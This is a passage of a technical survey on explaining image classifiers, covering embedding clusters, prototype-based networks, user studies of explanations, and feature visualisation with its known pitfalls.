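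*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that part of the problem is geometric and that more training could not remove it. According to its analysis, the cosine between a single image embedding and a single text embedding cannot accurately represent which property belongs to which object, where things are, and negation. The paper proposes keeping a table of similarities between every image patch and every word, and using a small network to score how well the image and text match from that table.

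Specially made images prove that two pictures with nearly the same embedding need not show the same thing. Sabour and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, found that changes too small for people to notice can give a picture almost the same internal representation as a completely different one. Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image. When they matched a late layer, people often could not recognise the result. Such images are unlikely to turn up in an ordinary photo collection.

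### Paintings by people and by image generators

Pictures of the same general kind can also lie apart because of something people hardly notice. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, compared 1,474 AI-generated paintings in traditional Western styles with European paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. A PCA plot of their CLIP embeddings largely separated the two groups, although PCA did not use information about which paintings were AI-generated. The same happened with a second collection and with other versions of CLIP.

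Asperti then altered the pictures to see which differences mattered. In greyscale, the groups overlapped only slightly more. They also stayed mostly separate after he reduced the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, but at 24 by 24 pixels they became thoroughly mixed. In a related test, a linear classifier was used to identify AI-generated paintings from random square crops. Its accuracy was 51.6% when the crop's side was 10% of the picture's shorter side, 76.3% at 20% and 94.3% at 40%. The signal therefore seems to come from medium-sized regions and needs neither fine detail nor the whole composition.

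He also re-saved every picture in the same file format, which left the embeddings unchanged. He concludes that compression isn't the cause, but this test can't rule it out, because re-saving a compressed picture preserves any traces that compression left in its pixels. The test with smaller pictures is better evidence, since shrinking a picture removes most fine compression traces.

A more serious problem is that the two collections are not matched for content. The AI-generated paintings came from 73 written prompts, and their subjects may differ systematically from those in a national gallery. Some of the separation could therefore come from differences in subject that a person would notice at once. A fairer comparison would pair each human painting with a generated one of the same scene in the same style.

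Asperti's other experiment avoids this problem by comparing a picture with a slightly altered copy of itself. He changed AI-generated paintings by less than 5% of the full brightness range at any point, so that they looked almost the same. The four paintings he reported started between −0.45 and 0.03 on the plot's main axis and moved between 0.21 and 0.47 units, mostly along that axis. He tried only a few pictures, but all of them behaved similarly.

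The plot also makes the two groups look more different than they are. Asperti notes that they lie fairly close together in CLIP's full embedding space. PCA plots a collection along the directions in which it varies most, so a difference between paintings can take up most of the plot even if it would hardly show among photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Using clusters to find a classifier's mistakes

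A cluster formed for the wrong reason can still be useful, because people can look at it and discover the fault. SpRAy found the watermarks by grouping heat maps, and people can group embeddings for the same purpose. Slice discovery does this systematically. It looks for slices, which are sets of pictures with something in common, on which a classifier does unusually badly.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 test pictures of cats, an error rate of 5%. If 60 of the pictures lie close together in an embedding and the classifier mislabels 30 of them, the error rate in that group is 50%. Someone who looks at the 60 pictures and notices that most show a cat on a sofa can hypothesize that the classifier fails more often on such pictures.

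Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) automated most of this in *Domino*. Their program embeds the test pictures with a vision-language model. It then groups them using the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions together, so that pictures in a group tend to be alike and produce the same kind of mistake. Finally, it looks for a text description whose embedding matches what distinguishes the group from the rest of its class.

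The embedding used to group the images doesn't have to come from the classifier. If it comes from CLIP, images with similar CLIP embeddings are grouped together, and the groups could easily fail to reveal a fault that depends on which way a cat is facing. Images that the classifier gets wrong would be mixed with images that have similar CLIP embeddings but that it gets right.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether slices, which are groups of images, help people form correct hypotheses. Fifteen participants examined 40 slices from two slice discovery algorithms and explained where they thought an object detector failed. The algorithms gave some benefit over a naive baseline, but participants had trouble turning a slice into a hypothesis.

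To check the hypotheses, the researchers searched for pictures that fitted a description such as "a cat on a sofa" by ranking the whole dataset by CLIP similarity to the text. The closest pictures may be unusually clear examples, on which the detector would do well whatever the hypothesis. As a control, the researchers compared the detector's performance on the 100 pictures closest to a plain description of each class with its performance on the whole class. In the final version, they ranked each picture by how much better it fitted the hypothesis than the plain class description.

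That correction still relies on CLIP to recognise what the hypothesis describes. CLIP-type models barely distinguish left from right, so people would have to sort the pictures themselves for a hypothesis about left and right. If the classifier does fail on new pictures of cats on sofas, the slice has predicted the errors but not identified their cause, which could be the sofa, the indoor light or the way a resting cat curls up. Photographing the same cat in the same pose and light, on and off the sofa, would help separate these possibilities.

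## Do similar examples and prototypes explain a decision?

An ordinary classifier's head multiplies the embedding by class vectors and doesn't compare the picture with other pictures. The explanation "It is a cat because its neighbours are cats" therefore describes a calculation the classifier doesn't perform, even if it predicts the labels well. Several research teams have built classifiers with a different head, which computes the answer from similarity to stored examples. For these classifiers the explanation is literally true, so they are the strongest case for treating closeness in an embedding as an explanation.

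### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, keep a trained network but change how it arrives at a label. Their program runs a new picture through the network and records the activations at every layer. At each layer it finds the k training pictures whose activations have the highest cosine with the new picture's, and notes their labels. For every class j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

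α(j) = number of neighbours, across all layers, whose label is not j

A low count α(j) means that the training pictures support class j. To judge whether a count is low, the program compares it with counts from a calibration set of labelled pictures not used in training. The support for class j is the fraction of calibration pictures whose count for their own correct class is at least α(j). The program chooses the class with the most support, and that support is the credibility of its answer.

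Suppose the program uses two layers and five neighbours at each. A cat picture's neighbours are three cats, a dog and a lorry at the early layer, and five cats at the later one. The number of neighbours without a given label is 2 for "cat", 9 for "dog" and "lorry", and 10 for "car". Suppose also that ten calibration pictures have counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Six of these counts are at least 2, one is at least 9 and none reaches 10, so the support is 0.6 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and "lorry", and 0 for "car". The program therefore answers "cat" with a credibility of 0.6.

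Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and lost almost no accuracy. Their method scored 99.1% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers and 93.6% on traffic signs, compared with 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% for the original networks. It was also better at flagging unfamiliar input. Its credibility scores were below 10% on distorted pictures and pictures from classes outside the training set, while the original networks' confidence was still 20% to 50%.

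The neighbours can also give a rough idea of where an error arises. If a panda's neighbours are pandas at the early layers and school buses at the later ones, something in between moved it, though the neighbours don't explain why. An error may also occur because no layer ever brought the picture near the other pandas, since two photographs of pandas can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Papernot and McDaniel argue that every error must involve a layer that moves the input out of its correct class, because the input starts there by definition, but an input can belong to a class without lying near its other members.

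### Comparing parts of pictures

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) went further and trained a network to make such comparisons. The team included Cynthia Rudin, the critic of after-the-fact explanations of black boxes. Their network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), compares parts of pictures instead of whole pictures. They tested it mainly on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species.

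The convolutional layers of an ordinary network, with two small layers added, turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patch embeddings. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each has as many entries as a patch embedding. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 patches, keeps the smallest and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

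Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the head of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to the stored head of its own species and 1.447 to that of a Brewer's sparrow. Solving the formula for the squared distances gives about 0.02 and 0.31.

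In a small hypothetical version with two classes and two prototypes per class, the picture shows a cat and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's ear | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Cat's muzzle | 0.04 | 3.3 |
| Dog's ear | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Dog's muzzle | 0.25 | 1.6 |

If each class counts only its own prototypes, each with a weight of 1, "cat" scores 7.9 and "dog" scores 3.6, so the probability of "cat" is about 0.99. Because the explanation is the same sum that produces the score, it correctly implies that deleting the prototype of the cat's ear lowers the cat score to 3.3 and changes the answer to "dog".

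Training has three stages. The first trains the feature extractor and the prototypes together. Besides cross-entropy, the loss includes a term that pulls at least one patch of each training picture towards a prototype of its own species, and another that pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other species. These two terms explicitly train the embeddings to cluster. In the second stage, the program moves each prototype onto the nearest patch embedding from a training picture of the same species, so that a patch of a real photograph can represent it. The third stage adjusts the weights in the final sum and pushes those for other species' prototypes towards zero.

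Moving the prototypes could change some answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only a little, the top two scores are far enough apart, and some further conditions hold. With ten prototypes per species, however, the gap between those scores must exceed 13.8, so the theorem doesn't cover close decisions.

ProtoPNet lost little accuracy. Across six base networks, it ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version (78.0% against 75.1% with VGG-19) to 3.5 points less accurate (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but anyone checking an answer then has three times as many prototypes to examine. All these figures are for photographs cropped around the bird.

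### Replacing the head of a trained classifier

ProtoPNet explains its own answers, not those of the ResNet or VGG it started from. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) describes KMEx, a method that takes less computation. It starts from an existing classifier and leaves the extractor unchanged. For each class, the standard k-means algorithm divides the embeddings of the training pictures into groups, usually five, and the centre of each group serves as a prototype. A new picture gets the class of the nearest prototype. The program displays each prototype as the training picture closest to it. With one prototype per class, KMEx would be the nearest-centroid rule that Papyan and colleagues compared with the head.

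The table gives results for five of the seven datasets that Gautam and colleagues used. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and the task on CelebA is to label faces as male or female. The last two columns compare heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer with the original classifier's heat maps. The divergence is 0 if the maps are identical.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, KMEx | Accuracy, ProtoPNet | Heat-map divergence, KMEx | Heat-map divergence, ProtoPNet |
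|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| House numbers | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 0.46 | 2.60 |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 0.72 | 4.79 |

KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original model's on all seven datasets. As with the trees of classes, though, similar accuracies don't guarantee the same answers. Given their accuracies on CIFAR-10, KMEx and the original could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of the pictures, although Papyan and colleagues' results suggest the rate is near the low end for a thoroughly trained network. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx is a different model, with prototypes that the original never used.

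The low heat-map divergences are also less informative than they look. Gautam and colleagues expected them because KMEx and the original model share an extractor, which performs most of the computation. KMEx scores well on this measure mainly because it keeps the extractor, which its prototypes don't explain.

They also found that 16% to 70% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, depending on the dataset, were never the closest one to any training image. KMEx had no such prototypes. They call these prototypes "ghosted" and regard them as unused, but a ghosted prototype can still affect a ProtoPNet score because ProtoPNet adds up similarities to all its prototypes.

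Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that many ordinary convolutional networks already have a similar form. Their embedding is the average of the patch embeddings, and averaging before or after taking a dot product gives the same result. Leaving out the bias,

score of a class = average over patches of (patch embedding · class vector)

One could therefore call each class vector a prototype. It would be a poor one, though. On three datasets, the average cosine between a class vector and the embeddings of its own class was only 0.46 to 0.51. With a single k-means centre per class, it was 0.79 to 0.93. (These cosines use the raw embeddings, whereas the alignment in neural collapse appears after subtracting the overall average.)

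Boubekki and Clemmensen then tried to extend the explanation to earlier parts of the network. On CUB, the original classifier scored 79.1% and KMEx 78.6%. When each patch counted as a vote for the class of its nearest k-means centre, accuracy was 75.2%. Adding features from two earlier blocks of layers produced more detailed maps of the picture's regions, but accuracy fell to 52.8%. They conclude that rigorously reinterpreting a convolutional network's existing operations can make it less of a black box. Their results support this for the network's last multiplication. For earlier operations, the prototypes reproduced the network's performance less well, and clustering a layer's output doesn't explain how the network computed it.

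*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) also adds prototypes, but without changing the classifier's answers. It multiplies the patch embeddings by an invertible matrix and the head by its inverse, the same kind of change that can alter a classifier's clusters while its scores stay fixed. Each entry of the embedding is represented by the five training pictures that activate it most. For a ResNet-18 and a photograph of a blue jay, these pictures looked random at first. The team then trained the matrix so that the other entries are close to zero at the spot where one entry peaks, and the new pictures were much more coherent. Accuracy on ImageNet was unchanged for all five networks tested, as it must be, because the matrix and its inverse cancel.

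EPIC therefore avoids the question of whether the new classifier agrees with the old one. But the random-looking pictures and the coherent ones are equally correct descriptions of the same classifier, and EPIC chose its matrix to produce coherent pictures. Their coherence is evidence that the embedding contains directions people can recognise, but it doesn't show that the original network used those directions to compute its answers.

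### What "looks like" means

All these classifiers compute one or more embeddings and compare them with stored vectors. The prototypes, distances and weights explain every step from the embedding to the answer, but not how the extractor turns pixels into the embedding. "This looks like that" therefore means that the extractor gives two pictures, or two patches, similar numbers. It doesn't show which properties of the pixels made the numbers similar. The explanation passes the prediction test, and the cause test for changes to the embedding or the prototypes, but it covers only the last part of the mechanism.

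Chen and colleagues go further and write that a small distance means the picture contains a patch that "has a similar concept to what the j-th prototype represents". The formula doesn't guarantee that. The training loss depends on distances and species labels, not on what people see in a patch.

Similar examples and prototypes offer some evidence about how a classifier reached a decision. The nearest patches to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. This consistency is reportedly typical, which is a good reason to think that the prototypes follow regularities people can recognise. But a set of albatross heads doesn't show whether the extractor responded to the bill, the dark plumage or the sea behind them.

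Some prototypes represent background. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest patches to these prototypes usually came from several species, and they can remove such prototypes automatically. But this filter would not remove a background that appears with only one species, which a classifier can use as a spurious cue because it predicts that species.

We can accept human explanations that stop at the same point because people see in much the same way. Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet to an ornithologist who identifies a bird by its head and wing bars. She can't explain how her brain recognises a wing bar, but if she says that two wings look alike, her listeners can check by looking and will usually notice the same resemblance. A network's user can't assume that the network relied on the resemblance they notice. Shown two photographs of horses, the user will naturally think of the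 horses, even if the extractor matched the watermarks.

### When the two kinds of similarity differ

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the gap between these two kinds of similarity in ProtoPNet. In one experiment they added specially crafted noise to images, and in the other they used the traces of JPEG compression. Both could distort the comparison with prototypes and produce incoherent decisions.

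The noise shows that similarity in the embedding doesn't guarantee that images look similar to a person, but few users will encounter crafted noise by accident. Compression is a more practical concern, because photographs from different sources are often compressed by different amounts. If one species' pictures came from a website that compressed them heavily, the compression could act as a spurious cue, like the horse watermarks. It would be harder to spot than the watermarks, because a prototype on a screen would still look like an ordinary part of a bird.

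The location of a match can mislead too. ProtoPNet marks the matching part of a photograph by stretching its 7-by-7 map of similarities to the photograph's size and drawing a box around the highest values. *ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) notes that a patch embedding can depend on the whole photograph, because information spreads between positions as it passes through the layers. A box around a wing therefore doesn't prove that the information came from the wing.

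Turbé and colleagues found that PIP-Net, a successor to ProtoPNet, was accurate and had consistent prototypes, but the patches it highlighted were not the parts that distinguished one class from another. The embeddings of those patches contained distinguishing information from elsewhere in the image.

### Better extractors and named parts

One reply is that the fault lies with particular extractors, not with prototypes. In *ComFe*, Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024) accept that a poor extractor makes the explanations nonsensical, so they use the self-supervised model DINOv2 with frozen weights. Their program groups an image's patches into five components, such as a bird's head, body and wings, and compares these with three prototypes per class and an equal number for background.

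Prototypes need not reduce accuracy. With the smallest version of DINOv2, ComFe scored 91.1% on car models and 83.0% on ImageNet, while an ordinary linear head scored 81.6% and 81.1%. ComFe was slightly worse on CUB, at 87.6% against 88.1%.

The choice of extractor probably helps. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out tests, DINOv2, which is trained without labels, came closer to people's fine distinctions than a label-trained network did, though a gap remained. But training without labels doesn't rule out spurious cues, as Kauffmann and colleagues' fish photographs show.

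ComFe's head is also less transparent than ProtoPNet's. It uses a transformer with 8 million weights to produce the five components, which adds a complicated computation between the patch embeddings and the prototypes. The results aren't always what a person would expect. On CUB, ComFe tended to treat birds' heads as uninformative, although heads are prominent in ProtoPNet's explanations. Mannix and colleagues attribute this to a background prototype that matches the heads of many species.

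Turbé and colleagues also built prototypes on a frozen DINOv2, but tried to use few enough for a person to inspect. Their network shares 39 prototypes among the 200 CUB species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and uses about six for each answer. Their network scored 85.2%, while a linear head on a large DINOv2 scored 90.5%.

They tested their explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of images of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. If an explanation names the beak, researchers can delete the beak from the image and check whether the classifier's output changes accordingly. This is more demanding than deleting a prototype inside the network because it applies the cause test to the pixels.

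Another reply is to explain the prototypes themselves, as the title of *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) suggests. One could change a single property of a picture and recompute its similarity to a prototype. If removing the colour lowered the similarity of a wing patch from 4.4 to 1.2, while blurring the feathers barely affected it, "looks like" would mean mainly "has a similar colour" in that case. A pair of pictures alone can't show the user this, but the method tests only the properties that somebody thought to vary.

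*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) divides pictures into larger parts and clusters the variants of each part. For example, it explains the label "Dodge Durango" by concepts such as "shiny metal grille" and "square-shaped lights", which are much clearer than a rectangle on a photograph. But the concepts are cluster centres that the network found without labels for grilles or lights, so the words are an interpretation of the clusters and need testing. The class score also includes a term for features outside the chosen parts, which the named concepts don't cover.

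### Do examples help people judge a classifier?

If prototypes explain a decision, people who see them should be better at predicting the classifier's answers or spotting its mistakes. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well heat maps help people classify ImageNet photographs and identify dog breeds. Overall, heat maps were no more effective than showing the nearest training pictures. On the dog breeds, heat maps made teams of people and AI perform worse than the AI alone.

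This result mildly favours neighbours, which did at least as well as a far more popular kind of explanation, but it doesn't establish that neighbours help much. Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well the teams performed, which is a reason to be cautious about automatic measures of faithfulness such as the one used for KMEx.

*HIVE* (2021) reports studies of four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 participants. The methods included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

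More recently, Borycki and colleagues ran two studies of EPIC with 60 participants per dataset and 20 questions per person. In one, participants saw a picture with an explanation and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. The table shows the results converted into the share of predictions that participants accepted. InfoDisent is another prototype method, and Grad-CAM produces heat maps.

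| Explanation | Dataset | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% |
| EPIC | CUB | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% |
| InfoDisent | CUB | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Grad-CAM | CUB | 72.4% | 67.2% |

With EPIC's explanations of bird species, people accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. With ProtoPNet's and InfoDisent's explanations of the same birds, they accepted right predictions more often, by about 20 and 23 points, but still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the reported spreads differ so much between methods that the teams must have calculated them differently. Borycki and colleagues compare the results with random guessing, but a comparison with people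 who saw no explanation would be more useful, since anyone can recognise many ImageNet objects without help.

In the other study, participants saw a picture with explanations for the classifier's two leading classes and had to identify which one it had chosen. Guessing would be right half the time. With EPIC, participants were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on CUB, a small but statistically significant improvement over guessing. LucidPPN, the best method in the comparison, reached 67.9% on CUB. ProtoPNet scored 51.5%, which was not significantly different from chance.

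ProtoPNet's result is striking because its head is so simple. Anyone with the similarity scores and weights could work out the chosen class by adding up the weighted scores. People who judge by eye have to rely on how alike the patches look, which seems to be a poor guide to how close the embeddings are.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which they do inconsistently. It also objects that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although many of these classifiers compare a picture with all their prototypes at once and depend on the scores. Showing the scores would be fairer to the method and make the classifier's answers easier to predict, but people could then predict them by comparing numbers, without knowing what made the patches similar.

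## What does opening the feature extractor add?

Prototypes and nearest neighbours explain what a classifier does with an embedding, but not why the extractor gave the picture that embedding. Some researchers therefore try to describe what each unit inside the extractor responds to and how the units combine to produce an answer. A good description could distinguish two networks that produce the same map for different reasons.

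### Working backwards to the pixels

A program synthesises a feature image by maximising a quantity that someone has chosen. According to *Feature Visualization*, this can be the activation of a unit at one position in the picture, the activation of a channel (the same unit applied at every position) or the score of a class. Maximising a class's probability gives worse images than maximising its score. One explanation is that the easiest way to raise a softmax probability is often to lower the other classes' scores, which doesn't make the picture a better example of the class.

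The program then adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter, and each step adds a small multiple of it to the image:

new image = old image + step size × gradient

A hypothetical unit takes only two neighbouring pixels as input, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its activation is 3x₁ − x₂, so the gradient is (3, −1). Adding 0.1 times the gradient to two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), gives (0.8, 0.4) and raises the activation from 1 to 2. Further steps end at (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, where the activation is 3. This synthesised image shows the edge that the unit detects.

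Regularisers, the constraints that practitioners add to suppress static, can hide what a unit detects. A common one is a penalty that grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels. In the example, if the program maximises 3x₁ − x₂ − 2(x₁ − x₂)², the best image becomes (1, 0.75), two bright pixels with hardly any edge between them. The activation there is only 2.25, and the picture wrongly suggests that brightening either pixel raises it. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that penalties on fine detail discourage real edges along with the noise.

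Most images in that article relied on a different restriction. Over 2,560 steps, the program repeatedly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. This reduced static that activates a unit only when its pixels line up exactly. The program also adjusted the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, which further reduced the static.

Even a faithful image of a unit may not have a simple description. One unit in the article responded to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. Calling it a cat unit would leave out its response to cars. The article treats such cases as evidence that single units may be the wrong things to study, and suggests looking at combinations of them.

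### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied the combinations of activations that occur in practice. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. They used UMAP to arrange these million lists of numbers on a plane, then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell and synthesised an image for each average. The resulting activation atlas shows recognisable patches of fur, water, fruit or printed text where an ordinary embedding map has dots.

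The team also estimated how much each set of activations contributed to each class's score:

contribution ≈ activations · gradient of the class score

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each activation. In the layer just before the head, scores depend linearly on activations, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate later layers. In earlier layers, the estimate treats the rest of the network as if it were linear.

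Carter and colleagues compared two classes by plotting activations from left to right according to how much more each contributed to one class's score than to the other's. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the same activations also supported several kinds of ball. They guessed that the network used one detector for both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, in which case a baseball might make it mistake a whale for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

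The team tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about 2 of every 5 photographs. This rose to about half when the team chose the most effective of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. They also compared every patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering part of the original object.

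This experiment tests causation, because the team used the atlas to predict an odd mistake and then produced it by changing the pixels. The success rate needs some caution, because the team picked the patches by hand, tested one network, and acknowledges that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. The results also don't fully confirm the explanation about teeth and stitching. Some other property of a baseball, such as its curved white surface, might push the network towards "shark". Pasting in a ball without stitching would help to settle this.

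The clustering contributed little to the discovery. Each activation's horizontal position came from its estimated effect on the class scores, while t-SNE only put similar activations near each other vertically so that people could find them. A map of whole photographs coloured by class might have shown whales near sharks, but it would not have given anyone a reason to think of a baseball.

The atlas gives some hints about the classifier's mechanism. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, its visualizations of the activations that support "fireboat" resemble windows, cranes and water, which suggests that later layers combine these features. But Carter and colleagues point out that an atlas doesn't show how activations combine, and that nothing links one layer's atlas to the next.

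### Synthesised images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthesised image can have nothing to do with what a unit does on photographs. (Robert Geirhos had also led the experiments on cats with elephant skin.) They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, which in simplified form works like this:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

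A = B + C

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F is an existing unit that responds to feathers, D is one that responds to doughnuts, and k is a large number. E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 8 and D = 2. Then B is 0, C is 8, and A has the same activation as the feather unit. During synthesis E is 0, so A copies the doughnut unit and the program draws a doughnut.

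The trick works because synthesised images look unlike photographs at every stage, from the first random noise to the finished picture. The added classifier told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the synthesised images showed the wrong classes, but the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version of the trick, the synthesised images showed the Mona Lisa.

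A second method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added a component that stays inactive at the levels photographs produce. With this component, the images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Such additions are unlikely in an ordinary network, so the team also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthesised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers before the last. For each layer, the team measured the rank correlation between the activations for synthesised images and those for photographs, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different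 classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. The evidence is strong for the images they tested, which were all synthesised for class units in the last layer of one network. It doesn't show that every synthesised image is misleading, because an image can activate unusual units in earlier layers and still contain something that raises the class score in photographs.

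Their theorems limit what a synthesised image could establish, even if the program found the perfect one. Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly each activates it. For neural networks in general, no rule based on this information can guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation on other images than a guess halfway between the two extremes. Nor can any such rule guarantee a correct answer about which extreme a new image's activation is closer to.

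Two units that each take two pixels as input show why. One computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their synthesised images are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. Seeing a unit's two extremes therefore doesn't guarantee that people can predict its activation on other images, even for some linear functions. This example doesn't show how often predictions fail in trained networks, where people may also know more about a unit than its extremes.

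### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the images on people. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more strongly, and would be right half the time by guessing.

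Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthesised images as references, and did about equally well with natural photographs or a mixture of both. Without references, they were right 60% of the time, while always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the other participants, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the others didn't do better.

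The synthesised images therefore helped a little, but they lacked the advantage over photographs expected if they isolated the cause of a unit's response. In an earlier study by the same group, photographs were more helpful than synthesised images when people had to choose between two different pictures. The squares had a fixed size and may have fitted some features badly, which could have hidden part of the benefit. Performance varied widely between units.

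The condition without references matters a lot in such studies. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which proposes a newer way of synthesising images, describes a pilot experiment in which people who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of trials. The placement of the covering squares had made the task too easy. Without that control condition, the researchers might have attributed this accuracy to the visualisations.

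These objections mostly don't apply to the baseball patches, because Carter and colleagues used the synthesised image only to form a guess, which they then tested on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using synthesised images to explore a network and other methods to confirm the resulting guesses. A synthesised image alone supports only weak predictions about a unit, and it doesn't show the steps by which the network computes the unit's activation.

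### Describing one network with another

SemanticLens, the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), uses natural images and a second network, such as CLIP, to describe the units of the network under study. It avoids synthesised images because these often fall outside the range of the training data.

For each unit, the program finds the images that activate it most strongly (30 were enough on ImageNet) and crops them to the parts that contributed to the activation. It then runs the crops through CLIP and averages their CLIP embeddings. Every unit now has a position in CLIP's space, and units that respond to similar things should lie close together there. People can group the units, name them or search for them with text. For a search, the program compares a phrase with each unit:

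match = cosine(phrase, unit) − cosine(empty phrase, unit)

Subtracting a unit's cosine with an empty phrase removes the similarity that the unit has to any text. If a unit has a cosine of 0.30 with "a watermark" and 0.20 with an empty phrase, its match is 0.10. Someone searching for "watermark" could find a suspicious unit in a horse classifier without looking through thousands of units by hand.

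The program can also compare two networks by finding each unit's closest match in the other network and averaging the cosines. The average can differ depending on which network's units are being matched. Suppose one network has units for fur and wheels, and another has the same two plus a unit for watermarks. Every unit in the first network has a close match in the second, but the watermark unit has no close match in the first.

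A separate step estimates how much each unit contributed to a particular answer by working backwards from the output, much as BiLRP does. With both kinds of information, Dreyer and colleagues can check whether a classifier relies on what experts would expect. For example, they compare a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule that doctors use to judge moles. They sort units into those that match a valid concept, a known spurious cue, or neither. The last group deserves attention because a search for expected concepts would miss it.

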